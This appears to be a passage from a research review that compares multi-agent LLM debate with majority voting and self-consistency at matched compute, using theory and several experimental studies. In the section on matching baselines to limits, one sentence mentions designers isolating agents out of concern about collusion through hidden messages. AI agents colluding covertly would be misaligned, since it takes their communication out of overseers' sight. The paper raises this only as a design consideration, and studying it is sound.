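Agents in a debate read each other's messages and also get a chance to revise their answers. Isolated self-correction gives them only the chance to revise. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's version, ten agents answer alone, then each is shown its own previous answer and prompted to revise it in two further rounds. The ten final answers then go to a vote. Debate follows the same steps but adds the peers' answers and reasoning to the prompt, so a difference in accuracy should come from that added text.

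Messages from other agents could affect an agent's answer for reasons unrelated to their content. For example, a longer prompt may distract a model or lead it to write more. For their noise control, Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the revision rounds but gave each agent reasoning about unrelated problems. If debate beats self-correction but not the noise control, the gain probably doesn't come from relevant messages. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the control is imperfect, since coherent reasoning about another problem may still demonstrate a useful calculation or format.

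The irrelevant-text and self-correction controls are more useful for explaining a performance gap than for measuring how much performance is lost to communication limits. Few designers would deploy a system whose agents read irrelevant text. Self-correction is a realistic design, but its agents read far less than agents in a debate, so a comparison at equal total tokens should give it more agents or more rounds.

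In what is often called self-refinement, one agent repeatedly revises a single answer, with no vote at the end. Yang and colleagues compared it with self-consistency on a set of competition maths problems, giving each method sixteen generations. With Qwen2.5-7B, self-consistency scored 81.3% and self-refinement 71.5%.

### The aggregator is part of the baseline

Every design with multiple agents that don't communicate needs an aggregator to combine their outputs. Among the debate approaches that Motger and colleagues surveyed, 46.4% use a majority vote, 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments, and 5.2% weight the votes.

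The rule for choosing an answer can matter more than the samples themselves. Wang, Wei and colleagues applied several rules to PaLM's answers on the school maths problems. Choosing the most common answer gave 74.4% accuracy. Choosing the answer with the highest average probability per sample, after adjusting for length, gave 22.1%, because a wrong answer that appeared once could beat a right answer that appeared twenty times.

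More elaborate weighting may help little when errors are correlated. Kohli tried weighting models by their accuracy, and also tried a method that estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. The threshold for accepting an answer also matters when one kind of mistake is worse than another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that shared errors can change which threshold is best.

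Researchers sometimes measure an aggregator's losses against a ceiling, the share of questions on which at least one agent was right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses a stricter version on logs of debates among three agents. The majority was right 74.3% of the time, and recognising every correct minority would have raised this to 84.3%. Such a ceiling means little with larger groups and few options, since ten agents guessing at random on four-option questions would include the right answer 94% of the time. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions about Colombian law, which is therefore weak evidence that the group knew the answers.

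Majority voting also requires answers that a program can recognise as the same. Two essays almost never match word for word, and two correct programs may share no lines. Tests can be used to choose between programs, but essays need a judge to pick one, and plans may need a merge step, in which a model reads all the drafts and writes a combined version.

A poor aggregator usually hurts silent agents more than communicating ones. Agents that have read one another's drafts tend to converge, so which final draft the system returns matters less than it does for silent agents, whose drafts remain different.

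With perfect tests, the silent system scores 61% on the nine attempts with a 10% chance of success each. If a communicating team scores 65% on the same task, the gap is 4 points. If the tests are replaced with a judge that accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, and the system returns an accepted answer at random, the silent system scores 34% and the gap is 31 points. The agents and their attempts are the same in both cases, so 27 of those points are due to the bad judge. A researcher who attributed them to the lack of communication would greatly overstate how much it lowers the score. The independent arm in Kim and colleagues' experiments on tasks with tools has a weakness of this kind.

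### Matching the baseline to the limit

| Limit | Baselines to run |
|---|---|
| No messages, short answers | Self-consistency with the strongest model, and an ensemble with the team's mix |
| No messages, output that a program can check | Best-of-N with tests |
| No messages, essays or plans | Best-of-N with a judge, and a merge step if the limit allows it |
| Sparse links or a cap on message length | The silent designs above, and the best design that uses the permitted messages |
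| A filter on what messages may contain | Isolated self-correction and the noise control, alongside the filtered system |

A system whose agents don't communicate also satisfies a limit that allows only sparse links. So if voting without communication beats sparse debate at the same compute budget, the loss from the limit is the unrestricted system's score minus the voting score.

The purpose of a communication limit determines whether a single agent with the whole compute budget is a permitted baseline. A single agent complies with any ban on messages between agents, and it suits a designer who only wants to save money. But it defeats the purpose if the designer separated the agents so that none of them sees all the data or controls every step. Judges and merge steps raise a similar problem because they read every agent's output. A program that counts votes passes on much less information,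 which may matter if the designer is worried about collusion through hidden messages. If each agent holds facts the others lack, the usual reference is a single agent with all the information.

For a fair test, researchers should run every permitted baseline that could plausibly score highest and report the strongest. On the maths problems that Yang and colleagues used, for example, a communicating team that scored 80% would lead self-refinement by 8.5 points but trail self-consistency by 1.3, with the same model and number of generations. Researchers should choose the strongest baseline on a separate set of questions, because taking the highest of several scores on the final test favours whichever baseline was lucky there and makes the loss from limiting communication look too small.

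## Why messages can add little at a fixed budget

There are three theoretical reasons to expect that messages will often improve answers no more than independent work would at the same budget. Agents may adopt wrong answers as readily as right ones, reading messages leaves less of the budget for thinking, and a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context the agent wrote it from. Each claim has been proved, but only under assumptions that hold for some tasks and not for others.

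### Agents that count one another's answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's opinion on a question with K possible answers as K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, where α₁ belongs to the correct answer. The numbers act as counts of evidence. With two options, an agent with (3, 2) and an agent with (300, 200) both favour the first option by three to two, but the agent with the small numbers changes its mind much more easily.

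To answer, the agent draws a list of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists, with the α values as its parameters. It then picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. Over both draws, it answers correctly with probability

p = α₁ / (α₁ + … + α_K).

After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for each time it reads that answer, and it counts its own last answer too. Bayes' rule gives exactly this update if the agent treats everyone's answers as draws from one unknown distribution.

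Suppose three agents start at (3, 2), so that each is right with probability 60%, and each reads all three answers.

| Correct answers in the first round | Probability | New α values | New chance that an agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | (6, 2) | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | (5, 3) | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | (4, 4) | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | (3, 5) | 37.5% |

The chances in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average 60%, the same as the agents' starting chance. More generally, if the α values add up to s and the agent reads d answers, each correct with probability p, its expected new chance of being right is (s·p + d·p)/(s + d) = p.

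Choi and colleagues prove that whenever an agent's chance of being right equals the average chance among the agents it reads, itself included, that chance is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. A single debate may move them towards or away from the right answer, but these movements cancel out on average.

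Voting does change the expected result, because it turns a small lead for the correct answer into a larger one, as in the jury theorem. Choi and colleagues prove a version for several options. If the correct answer leads the runner-up by Δ and there are n > K/Δ² voters, the vote is right with probability of at least

1 − exp[−n(Δ/√K − 1/√n)²],

which approaches 1 as n grows. This guarantee only starts at large n. With four options and a lead of 20 points, it requires more than 100 voters, so for a small team it is better to calculate the vote directly.

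The martingale theorem applies to individual agents, whereas a debate usually ends in a vote. In the example, a vote over the three initial answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 64.2% of the time. The vote gets slightly worse because all three agents have updated on the same answers, so an unlucky first round makes all of them more likely to be wrong. The debate has used six calls by then, and a vote over six independent answers would be right 68.3% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip.

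### Updates that favour the truth

These calculations assume that a wrong answer moves an agent as far as a right one does. The model includes what peers answered but not why, so it treats an agent that finds a dropped term in its sum after reading two peers' working the same way as an agent that gives in to two peers who are wrong. It therefore shows that exchanging conclusions doesn't help on average. The theorem leaves open the empirical question of whether agents respond better to good reasons than to bad ones. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the martingale as a boundary case that useful debates have to depart from.

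Measurements by Choi and colleagues suggest that real updates can be biased toward or away from the correct answer. They describe average accuracy per agent as essentially flat across rounds, which was true on most of their tasks. But with Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds on formal logic, and with Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 63.4% to 69.8% after one round on arithmetic.

They also tested a deliberately biased version, in which an agent that once gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. But the rule needs the answer key, so it resembles best-of-N with a perfect verifier. The result confirms that a bias towards the truth would help, but it doesn't show that messages can create one.

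A sparse topology does not create such a bias either, although Choi and colleagues show that the martingale condition can fail in a ring. Suppose four agents start with α values of (1, 1) and only one is right in the first round. Expected accuracy falls to 40% for that agent and its two neighbours, and to 20% for the agent opposite. The agent opposite then reads those two neighbours, which are more likely to be right than it is, so its expected accuracy rises in the next round, while theirs falls by the same total amount. If all agents start with the same α values, each agent's expected accuracy, calculated before the debate begins, stays the same from round to round in any topology, because every update is a weighted average whose weights don't depend on which answers are right.

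Mixing agents can raise average accuracy if the better-informed ones are also harder to persuade. For example, suppose an expert at (18, 2) is right 90% of the time and a novice at (1, 1) is right half the time. After each reads both answers, the expert's expected accuracy falls to 88.2% and the novice's rises to 60%, so their average rises from 70% to 74.1%. The average rises because the expert's larger α values make it harder to persuade. If the novice were harder to persuade instead, the average would fall. Debate can therefore help even when agents don't understand one another's arguments, as long as the more accurate agents are also more confident.

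### Reading at the expense of thinking

The martingale model treats reading as free. Nguyen and colleagues instead assume that an agent's prompt and its answer must fit into one window of W tokens. If the question takes up q tokens, each peer's message m, and fixed overhead such as instructions c, an agent in a full debate among n agents has

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

tokens left for its own reasoning. Every additional agent takes m tokens of thinking away from all the others.

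How much this hurts depends on the ability curve, which gives the accuracy of a single agent that may generate at most g tokens:

β(g) = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ).

Here p_max is the accuracy the agent approaches with a large enough output budget, g₀ is the output length at which accuracy reaches half of p_max, and κ controls how steeply accuracy rises. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the curve to single-agent runs with different output caps. On school maths problems, g₀ for Qwen2.5-7B was 256 tokens, roughly the length of a typical solution (the median length of its uncapped answers was 264 tokens).

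To get from one agent to a group, they combine the effective number of votes, n_eff, with the correct answer's margin over the most popular wrong one, δ = (1 + w)β − w, where w is the share of errors that fall on that wrong answer. Predicted group accuracy rises with

S = δ · √n_eff.

As n grows, √n_eff rises but δ falls. Because votes are correlated, the proportional gain from another vote shrinks roughly as 1/n² once the group is large. The proportional loss grows without limit as δ approaches zero, because each lost token then removes a larger share of what is left. If adding agents helps at first, S must therefore peak at some finite group size and then fall. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the curve they use has only one such peak, and that it comes at a smaller group size when errors are more correlated.

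Their measurements for Qwen2.5-7B on school maths provide a worked example. The question takes 128 tokens, each message 320 and the overhead 64; p_max is 87.4% and κ is 6.9. The example sets W to 2,000, the error correlation to 0.35 and w to 0.4, which are close to the measured values.

| Agents | Tokens left to think | Accuracy of one answer | Margin δ | Effective votes | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
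| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 0.82 | 2.08 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | −0.16 | 2.18 | −0.24 |

With up to five agents, reading messages does almost no harm, because each agent still has more tokens left than a solution needs. With six, each agent has only 208 tokens left, fewer than a typical solution needs. Most answers are then wrong or unfinished, the margin is negative, and voting amplifies the most popular error. If the six agents exchanged no messages, each would keep 1,808 tokens and they would reach an S of 1.22.

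#### When debate can beat the vote

Silent agents always have at least as much room as debaters, so debate can only win if reading peers makes an agent more accurate than thinking time alone could. Let Δp be the amount by which reading raises the ceiling p_max, φ(g) = β(g)/p_max the fraction of the ceiling an agent reaches with g tokens, and g_s = W − q − c the room a silent agent has. Nguyen and colleagues show that, for the same number of equally correlated votes, debate can beat the silent vote only if

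Δp · φ(g) > p_max · [φ(g_s) − φ(g)].

The left side is the accuracy the messages add, and the right side is the accuracy the agent loses by having less room to reason.

In the worked case with five agents, a Δp of about 0.6 percentage points would offset the loss. With six agents, Δp would have to be about 366 points, which is impossible because a ceiling of 87.4% can rise by at most 12.6 points.

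Nguyen and colleagues estimated Δp by comparing agents that had read one peer's answer with agents that had read none, using the same generation budget for both. For Qwen2.5-7B on these problems, Δp was −2.0 points, so the condition fails at every group size. For Falcon3-7B, it was +2.3 points. Falcon's ability curve puts the required gain at about 0.2 points with four agents and 2.1 with five, so the condition holds in both cases, though barely with five. Debate may still not win, because agents that read one another tend to make more similar errors. This lowers the effective number of votes, which the inequality assumes stays the same.

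#### How far the window argument reaches

The collapse disappears if each agent has a separate allowance for reading, so that messages don't take tokens away from reasoning. This is equivalent to setting m to zero in the equation for g. The number of tokens each agent has for reasoning then no longer depends on the number of agents, S rises with each added agent until correlation limits it, and the condition for debate becomes Δp > 0. However, a researcher who matches total tokens would still count the tokens used for reading and give the silent system more votes to match.

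Very large windows have nearly the same effect. With a 32,000-token window, a 200-token question and 500-token messages, an agent could read 43 peers and still have 10,000 tokens to think with. The theory matters most when a designer sets a tight limit to save money, or when solutions are very long. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with at most 12 billion parameters and values of g₀ between 137 and 478 tokens. They expect the collapse at larger windows in models whose solutions run to thousands of tokens.

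The theory also makes three simplifications that a designer should check. It assumes that a higher token limit never makes an agent worse. It applies a model's average accuracy to every question, although voting helps on some questions and hurts on others. And it limits the tokens per agent instead of the total for the system, so it doesn't count the extra tokens each debater uses in a second call to revise its answer.

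### What a message can contain

Tran and Kiela compare a team with one agent that has the whole context. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents compute from C, perhaps with some randomness. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

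A summary can lose facts that were in the original, but it cannot gain any.

The same holds for errors. P_e(X) is the lowest error rate that any decision rule could achieve by looking only at X. Someone who holds the context C could generate the same messages M from it and apply the best rule for M, with the same error rate, so P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M). Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent with full access to the context is guaranteed to do at least as well as a team that works from messages.

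This proof is correct, but it doesn't show that debate loses information, because debaters read messages in addition to the question. If M comes entirely from C, then C and M together contain exactly as much information about the answer as C alone. The inequality therefore predicts a tie for debate on a shared question. It predicts a loss only where messages replace the original material, such as in a chain whose last agent sees only summaries.

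The guarantee also applies to an ideal predictor, which uses the best possible rule and has unlimited computation. For example, the number 8,633 completely determines its two prime factors, so an ideal predictor always finds them and no message can add information. But the message "try 89" is very useful to an agent with a small budget, because it replaces a long search with one division, which gives 97. Communication can save computation in the same way on any maths or logic problem whose answer follows from the question, even though it adds no information in the formal sense. This saving matters at a fixed budget because the budget limits computation.

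A single agent would match a team if it wrote out everything the team would have written, which takes roughly the same number of generated tokens, but real models don't do this unprompted. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a single agent up to 8,192 tokens, but on school maths its accuracy stopped improving at about 275. Debate groups beat it by 4.9 and 9.9 points with the two models tested, and silent votes had the same advantage. A single agent also can't easily reproduce a set of independent attempts in one long context, because it can see its earlier attempts while it writes the later ones.

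The argument also assumes that the single agent sees everything. A peer that has searched the web or queried a private database can send facts that were never in C. Even an agent that has all the material may not use it well. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃, in which noise, distractors or missing passages make the relevant facts harder to recover. The inequality still guarantees that C has at least as much information as the messages, but C̃ may have less. Their theory therefore predicts that the single agent's advantage will shrink as its use of the context gets worse, and that a well-designed team may overtake it.

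### Where a real gain remains possible

None of these arguments rules out a communication gain when agents hold different information. Suppose two agents must add two numbers from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and each agent knows only one of them. Without communicating, neither agent can be right more than 10% of the time, no matter how much they think or vote. A message of a few tokens raises the maximum accuracy to 100%, so Δp is 90 points, and the message uses almost none of the tokens available for thinking. Because no single agent has the full context, the message does more than add to a count of answers, and the data processing inequality doesn't apply. The inequality would apply again if the designer could give one agent both numbers.

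A team can be worthwhile for long material even when one agent could hold all of it. In an invented example, a document contains four facts, all needed for the answer, and an agent reading the whole document picks up each one with probability 80%. It finds all four only 41% of the time. Four agents that each read a quarter might find their own fact 95% of the time. If they then pass on each fact they find with probability 97%, the team has all four 72% of the time. Both the team and the single agent read the document once in total. The result would reverse if agents often left the crucial fact out of their messages.

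On a shared question that fits comfortably in the context, the remaining possibility is that correct answers are easier to recognise than to produce. Zhao and colleagues split the gain from debate into parts that make this precise. Let v be the share of questions on which a vote over the initial answers is right, and h the share on which that vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. If debate recovers a fraction r of the latter, solves a fraction s of the questions that no agent had right, and spoils a fraction l of those the vote had right, then

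gain over the initial vote = h·r + (1 − v − h)·s − v·l.

With v = 70%, h = 15%, r = 40%, s = 10% and l = 8%, debate gains 6 points from correct minorities and 1.5 from new solutions, but loses 5.6 when agents abandon correct answers, for a net gain of 1.9. Because the vote is usually right already, even a small tendency to abandon correct answers cancels most of the gain. At equal budget, debate is better only if the 1.9 points exceed what the extra calls would have added as votes.

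For a group to settle on a correct minority answer, the evidence for that answer must outweigh the majority's extra votes. Suppose three agents give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and the language model had no prior preference between them. In Zhao and colleagues' model, checking the reasoning must then favour the right answer by more than the equivalent of one vote. Factoring easily meets this requirement, because an agent can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors, such as 89 and 97. A question about an obscure date probably doesn't, because an agent that doesn't know the date has little to check a peer's claim against.

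Even then, agents may not need to communicate, since best-of-N with a good verifier can also recover a correct minority answer. Messages have a clearer advantage when an agent can repair a peer's partly correct work and reach an answer that no agent had at the start, which is the s term in the equation. Zhao and colleagues report that interaction produced larger gains than applying the same final step directly to the initial answers, so better selection among those answers doesn't explain the whole effect on their tasks.

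## Debate against independent voting at equal budgets

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate outperformed a single agent, and other researchers soon compared debate with voting. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test by Huang and colleagues (2024), in which three agents debated school maths problems for two rounds and did no better than self-consistency with a similar amount of compute. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues, 2024) and *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made similar comparisons. According to Ferreira and colleagues, both found that debate among copies of one model often fails to beat self-consistency or majority voting at the same budget. Zhang and colleagues saw more promise in debates among different models.

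Experiments from 2026 cover many more models and budgets. Most of them favour voting or find a tie, but a few favour debate.

### Debate and nine votes on 23 models

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models with public weights, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. For each model, three copies debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers. Every system answered the same 100 questions per task. The scores are percentages averaged over the models.

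| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate scored 4.0 points higher than a single agent and nine votes scored 4.4 points higher, so the communication gain was −0.4 points. The difference between debate and voting is unlikely to be chance only on commonsense questions. Debate's small lead on arithmetic comes from one model, Phi-4-mini, which scored 96% alone and in debate but only 67% in the vote. Without that model, voting leads on arithmetic by 0.4 points.

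Debate tied with independent voting when both made nine generations and wrote nearly the same number of tokens. Counting the budget this way favours debate, which used 3.4 times as many total tokens because debaters also read their peers' answers. Debate also took 1.6 times as long. At equal total tokens, the vote could have had about 31 answers instead of nine.

Both methods' lead over a single agent may be somewhat inflated. Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 17% on four-option academic questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ferreira and colleagues' scoring program marks answers it can't parse as wrong, so weak models may gain from extra generations partly because the program can then parse at least one answer.

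The debaters did correct one another. Of all agent-problem pairs, 7.6% went from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Under the martingale model these changes would cancel out, so the debaters' updates favoured correct answers here. Voting on nine independent answers still matched debate with the same number of generations.

Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams that each mixed three models, a vote over the initial answers scored 84.6%. One exchange of messages raised this to 87.2%, and after three more it was 87.0%. A third round of debate thus adds three calls for almost no gain. Stopping a three-agent debate after one exchange may be more efficient, but Ferreira and colleagues have no matching control for it because they ran votes over 9, 15 and 21 answers, not over six.

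Ferreira and colleagues also had the models write biographies of computer scientists, and other models judged each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the judges could verify, 55.6% were correct after debate and 64.6% were correct in the independent biographies. This result deserves little weight because the second figure pools claims from nine biographies, which no user would receive as one answer. A single independent biography scored 54.6%, and Ferreira and colleagues attribute part of the 10-point difference between the single and pooled scores to pooling and to unrepresentative single drafts.

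### Teams that mix models

Ferreira and colleagues then built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with nine votes, three from each of its models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of problems, the gap was 0.93 points. Debate beat voting in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task, but the median difference was zero, so ties were common.

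Debate worked better for stronger teams. Teams of only strong models scored 0.44 points higher in debate than in the vote, while teams of one middling and two weak models scored 2.87 points lower. Teams of five agents running on four models tied with votes over fifteen answers. In one variant of these larger teams, debate led by 2.8 points on academic questions, but this was its only clear lead among the 20 combinations of team type and task, so it may be due to chance.

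Mixing different models helped even when they exchanged no messages, because it made each model's errors easier to outvote. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak or middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate gained an average of 13.5 points over the best member, while voting gained 16.4. Weighting votes by each model's solo accuracy increased voting's overall lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points.

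Prompting for diversity did not help either. When Ferreira and colleagues told copies of one model to adopt very different personas, the average debate score fell from 84.4% to 81.9%.

### When reading and thinking share a window

Nguyen and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four tasks, with seven window sizes and seven group sizes, for a total of 980 settings. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. Voting was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, and the difference was not significant in the rest.

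In each setting, debate and voting had the same context window and number of agents, but not the same total tokens. Debaters answered twice and voters once, so debate made twice as many calls, but reading each other's answers left debaters less room to think.

The lack of room mattered most in small windows. With 1,200-token windows, voting led debate by an average of 42 points, but many debaters had almost no room left to answer. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the settings where this happened, the lead was 13.7 points.

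Averaged over all settings, voting scored 69.3% and debate 55.0%. But that average includes groups too large for their window, which a designer would not deploy. At the group size that worked best for debate in each window, voting scored 69.4% and debate 67.8%, so poorly chosen group sizes account for most of the gap.

The remaining gap nearly disappears in large context windows. Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on school maths in windows from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, with each method using its best group size. The difference ranged from 0.4 points in favour of voting to 0.7 points in favour of debate, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Banning messages would therefore lower this model's score on this task little, if at all, in small or large windows.

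### One agent, a debate and a judged ensemble

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent against teams of agents on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They conclude that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every thinking budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and both question sets.

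| Requested thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Judged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |

Debate led by 8 points at 100 tokens, partly because Gemini's interface gave teams far more thinking than Tran and Kiela requested. With the two open models, the lead averaged only 2.2 points.

The rule for ties was lenient because it counted two systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, which can happen even when the difference between them is statistically significant. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES at 500 tokens, debate scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%, a gap that would matter to a designer.

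In the judged ensemble, several agents answered independently, and a judge picked one answer. The experiment did not include a vote. At budgets of 100 and 500 tokens, debate beat this ensemble in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, question set and budget. But the ensemble looks like a poor baseline, so this result is weak evidence that messages help.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES at 500 tokens, the judged ensemble scored 40.0%, 20 points below the single agent. A judge that picked at random would score the average accuracy of the answers it was given, so either those answers were much worse than the single agent's or the judge chose worse than chance. Both are plausible, because each ensemble member had only a share of the thinking budget and sampled at a higher temperature, and a confident wrong answer may sway a judge that doesn't know the facts behind a question.

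The debate arm used a different final step, in which an aggregator read the candidates' answers and their critiques of one another and could write its own answer. The gap between debate and the ensemble therefore combines the effects of messages, temperature, the number of agents and the final step. A majority vote would have been a better control, and was feasible because the answers are short.

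The aggregator may also help explain why Nguyen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about single agents, since several independent attempts beat one long attempt only if the system can combine them well. In their experiments, debate beat one long chain of reasoning on academic questions too, by 0.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 8.9 with Falcon3-7B, and silent voting had the same advantage.

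### Experiments in which debate wins

#### Debate and mixture-of-agents on a 70B model

Wunderlich and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic multiple-choice test MMLU. They measured budgets in estimated computing time, including the time a processor takes to load the model's weights. The largest budget was about 20 times the compute of one answer.

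They also tested mixture-of-agents. In the first layer, several agents answer independently. In each later layer, every agent reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one, until a single aggregator writes the final answer in the last layer. Agents see only the previous layer's answers, so their prompts don't grow with each layer. In this experiment, all the agents ran on the same model.

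| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 2.7. These are each method's best scores within the same maximum budget, though the methods didn't all use the same amount of compute. This matches the definition of the capability tax, which compares the best designs within a budget. Self-consistency had already levelled off at about ten answers, so more samples would probably not have closed the gap. At face value, these results imply that banning messages would lower this model's score on this benchmark by 2.7 points.

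The estimate is uncertain, because 1.3 points is only 13 questions out of 1,000. A score of 70% on that many questions has a 95% confidence interval of nearly 3 points either way. The gap between two systems is measured more precisely when both answer the same questions. But Wunderlich and colleagues also tried about a dozen combinations of agents and rounds for debate, and only a handful of sample sizes for self-consistency. Comparing the highest score from each method therefore favors debate, which had more chances to score well by luck.

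It is also unclear how much of mixture-of-agents' lead depends on communication between the agents. With two layers, the method consists of independent answers and a merge step, which some communication limits would allow. Scores kept rising up to four layers, so repeatedly reading earlier answers seems to have helped, but the fairest way to measure the effect of banning messages would be to compare the deeper version with the two-layer version.

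#### Debate under a shared token ceiling

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limited every system to 960 generated tokens per question. Three voters could write up to 320 tokens each. In the debate, two agents each wrote an opening answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator gave the verdict.

| Model and task | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
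|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, school maths | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

On MuSiQue, debate beats voting by 0.7 points on average, and the lead comes entirely from Llama. On school maths, voting leads by 9 points on average, but neither model's result is a good test. Ministral's vote scored 16 points below its single answer, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen temperature. Llama's debaters had only 192 tokens for their opening answers, whereas Qwen2.5-7B used about 275 on such problems when Nguyen and colleagues gave it a generous limit. Many of Llama's opening responses may therefore have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

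Debate and voting had the same token limit, but debate used far more tokens. On MuSiQue, the median was between 26 and 117 tokens for three votes, depending on the model, and between 422 and 518 for debate. With as many tokens as debate used, even the model with the longer answers could have produced more than ten votes.

More votes might have removed part of Llama's deficit. On 74 of the 300 questions, its three voters gave three different answers, so there was no majority. The vote was right on 16% of these questions and debate on 35%. On the remaining questions, debate did slightly worse than voting. When all three voters had agreed, debate corrected 17 wrong answers and spoiled 18 right ones. Extra votes would probably not have corrected those 17.

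This suggests a mixed design that votes first and starts a debate only if all three answers differ. It scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method for each model. The confidence intervals for these gains include zero, and the questions that go to debate get a second token budget. Still, a designer whose agents can exchange messages could limit debate to these questions, so results from always-on debate may understate what communication can add.

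#### Debate against twenty votes

The largest average lead for debate comes from Zhao and colleagues. They compared a vote over 20 answers from Qwen3-4B with five-round debates among four agents, which also take 20 generations. They took the majority answer at round 3 as the debate's result. Averaged over eight question sets, debate scored 74.8% and voting 71.6%.

Most of this 3.2-point lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Across the other seven sets, debate leads by only 0.8 points and is ahead on four, behind on two and level on one. On the moral questions, the agents may have shared an error that voting preserved and messages corrected, but a 12-question difference in one subject is not enough to establish this.

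### Why the results disagree

The table shows how far debate was ahead of voting in each comparison, in percentage points. Negative numbers favour voting.

| Study | Models | What the researchers held equal | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open models | Nine generations | −0.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 80 mixed teams | Nine generations | −1.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five models, 3B to 12B | Window and group size, at debate's best size | −1.6 |
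| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Maximum computing time | +1.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Two 8B models, MuSiQue only | Maximum generated tokens | +0.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Twenty generations | +3.2 |

**Context windows.** Nguyen and colleagues point out that Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context, so reading didn't reduce the room for thinking. This explains why voting never led by close to 42 points in the other experiments, but not why debate sometimes wins, because Nguyen and colleagues found a tie in large windows. Ferreira and colleagues also found a tie after rerunning any debate whose transcript overflowed its window.

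Harder questions don't consistently give debate an advantage over voting, and studies can disagree even on the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, Wunderlich and colleagues found debate ahead by 1.3 points, but Ferreira and colleagues found voting ahead by 2.0. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Ferreira and colleagues measured 54.3% for debate and 54.9% for voting, while Zhao and colleagues found debate ahead by 3.2 points on GPQA.

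Two other results on difficulty are less informative than they look. Wunderlich and colleagues report that extra compute added 9.0 points on hard questions and 2.2 on easy ones, but these figures pool all the methods, including voting. Hu and colleagues found that Llama's debates gained 13 points on three-step questions but less on two-step and four-step ones, so the benefit did not rise steadily with difficulty.

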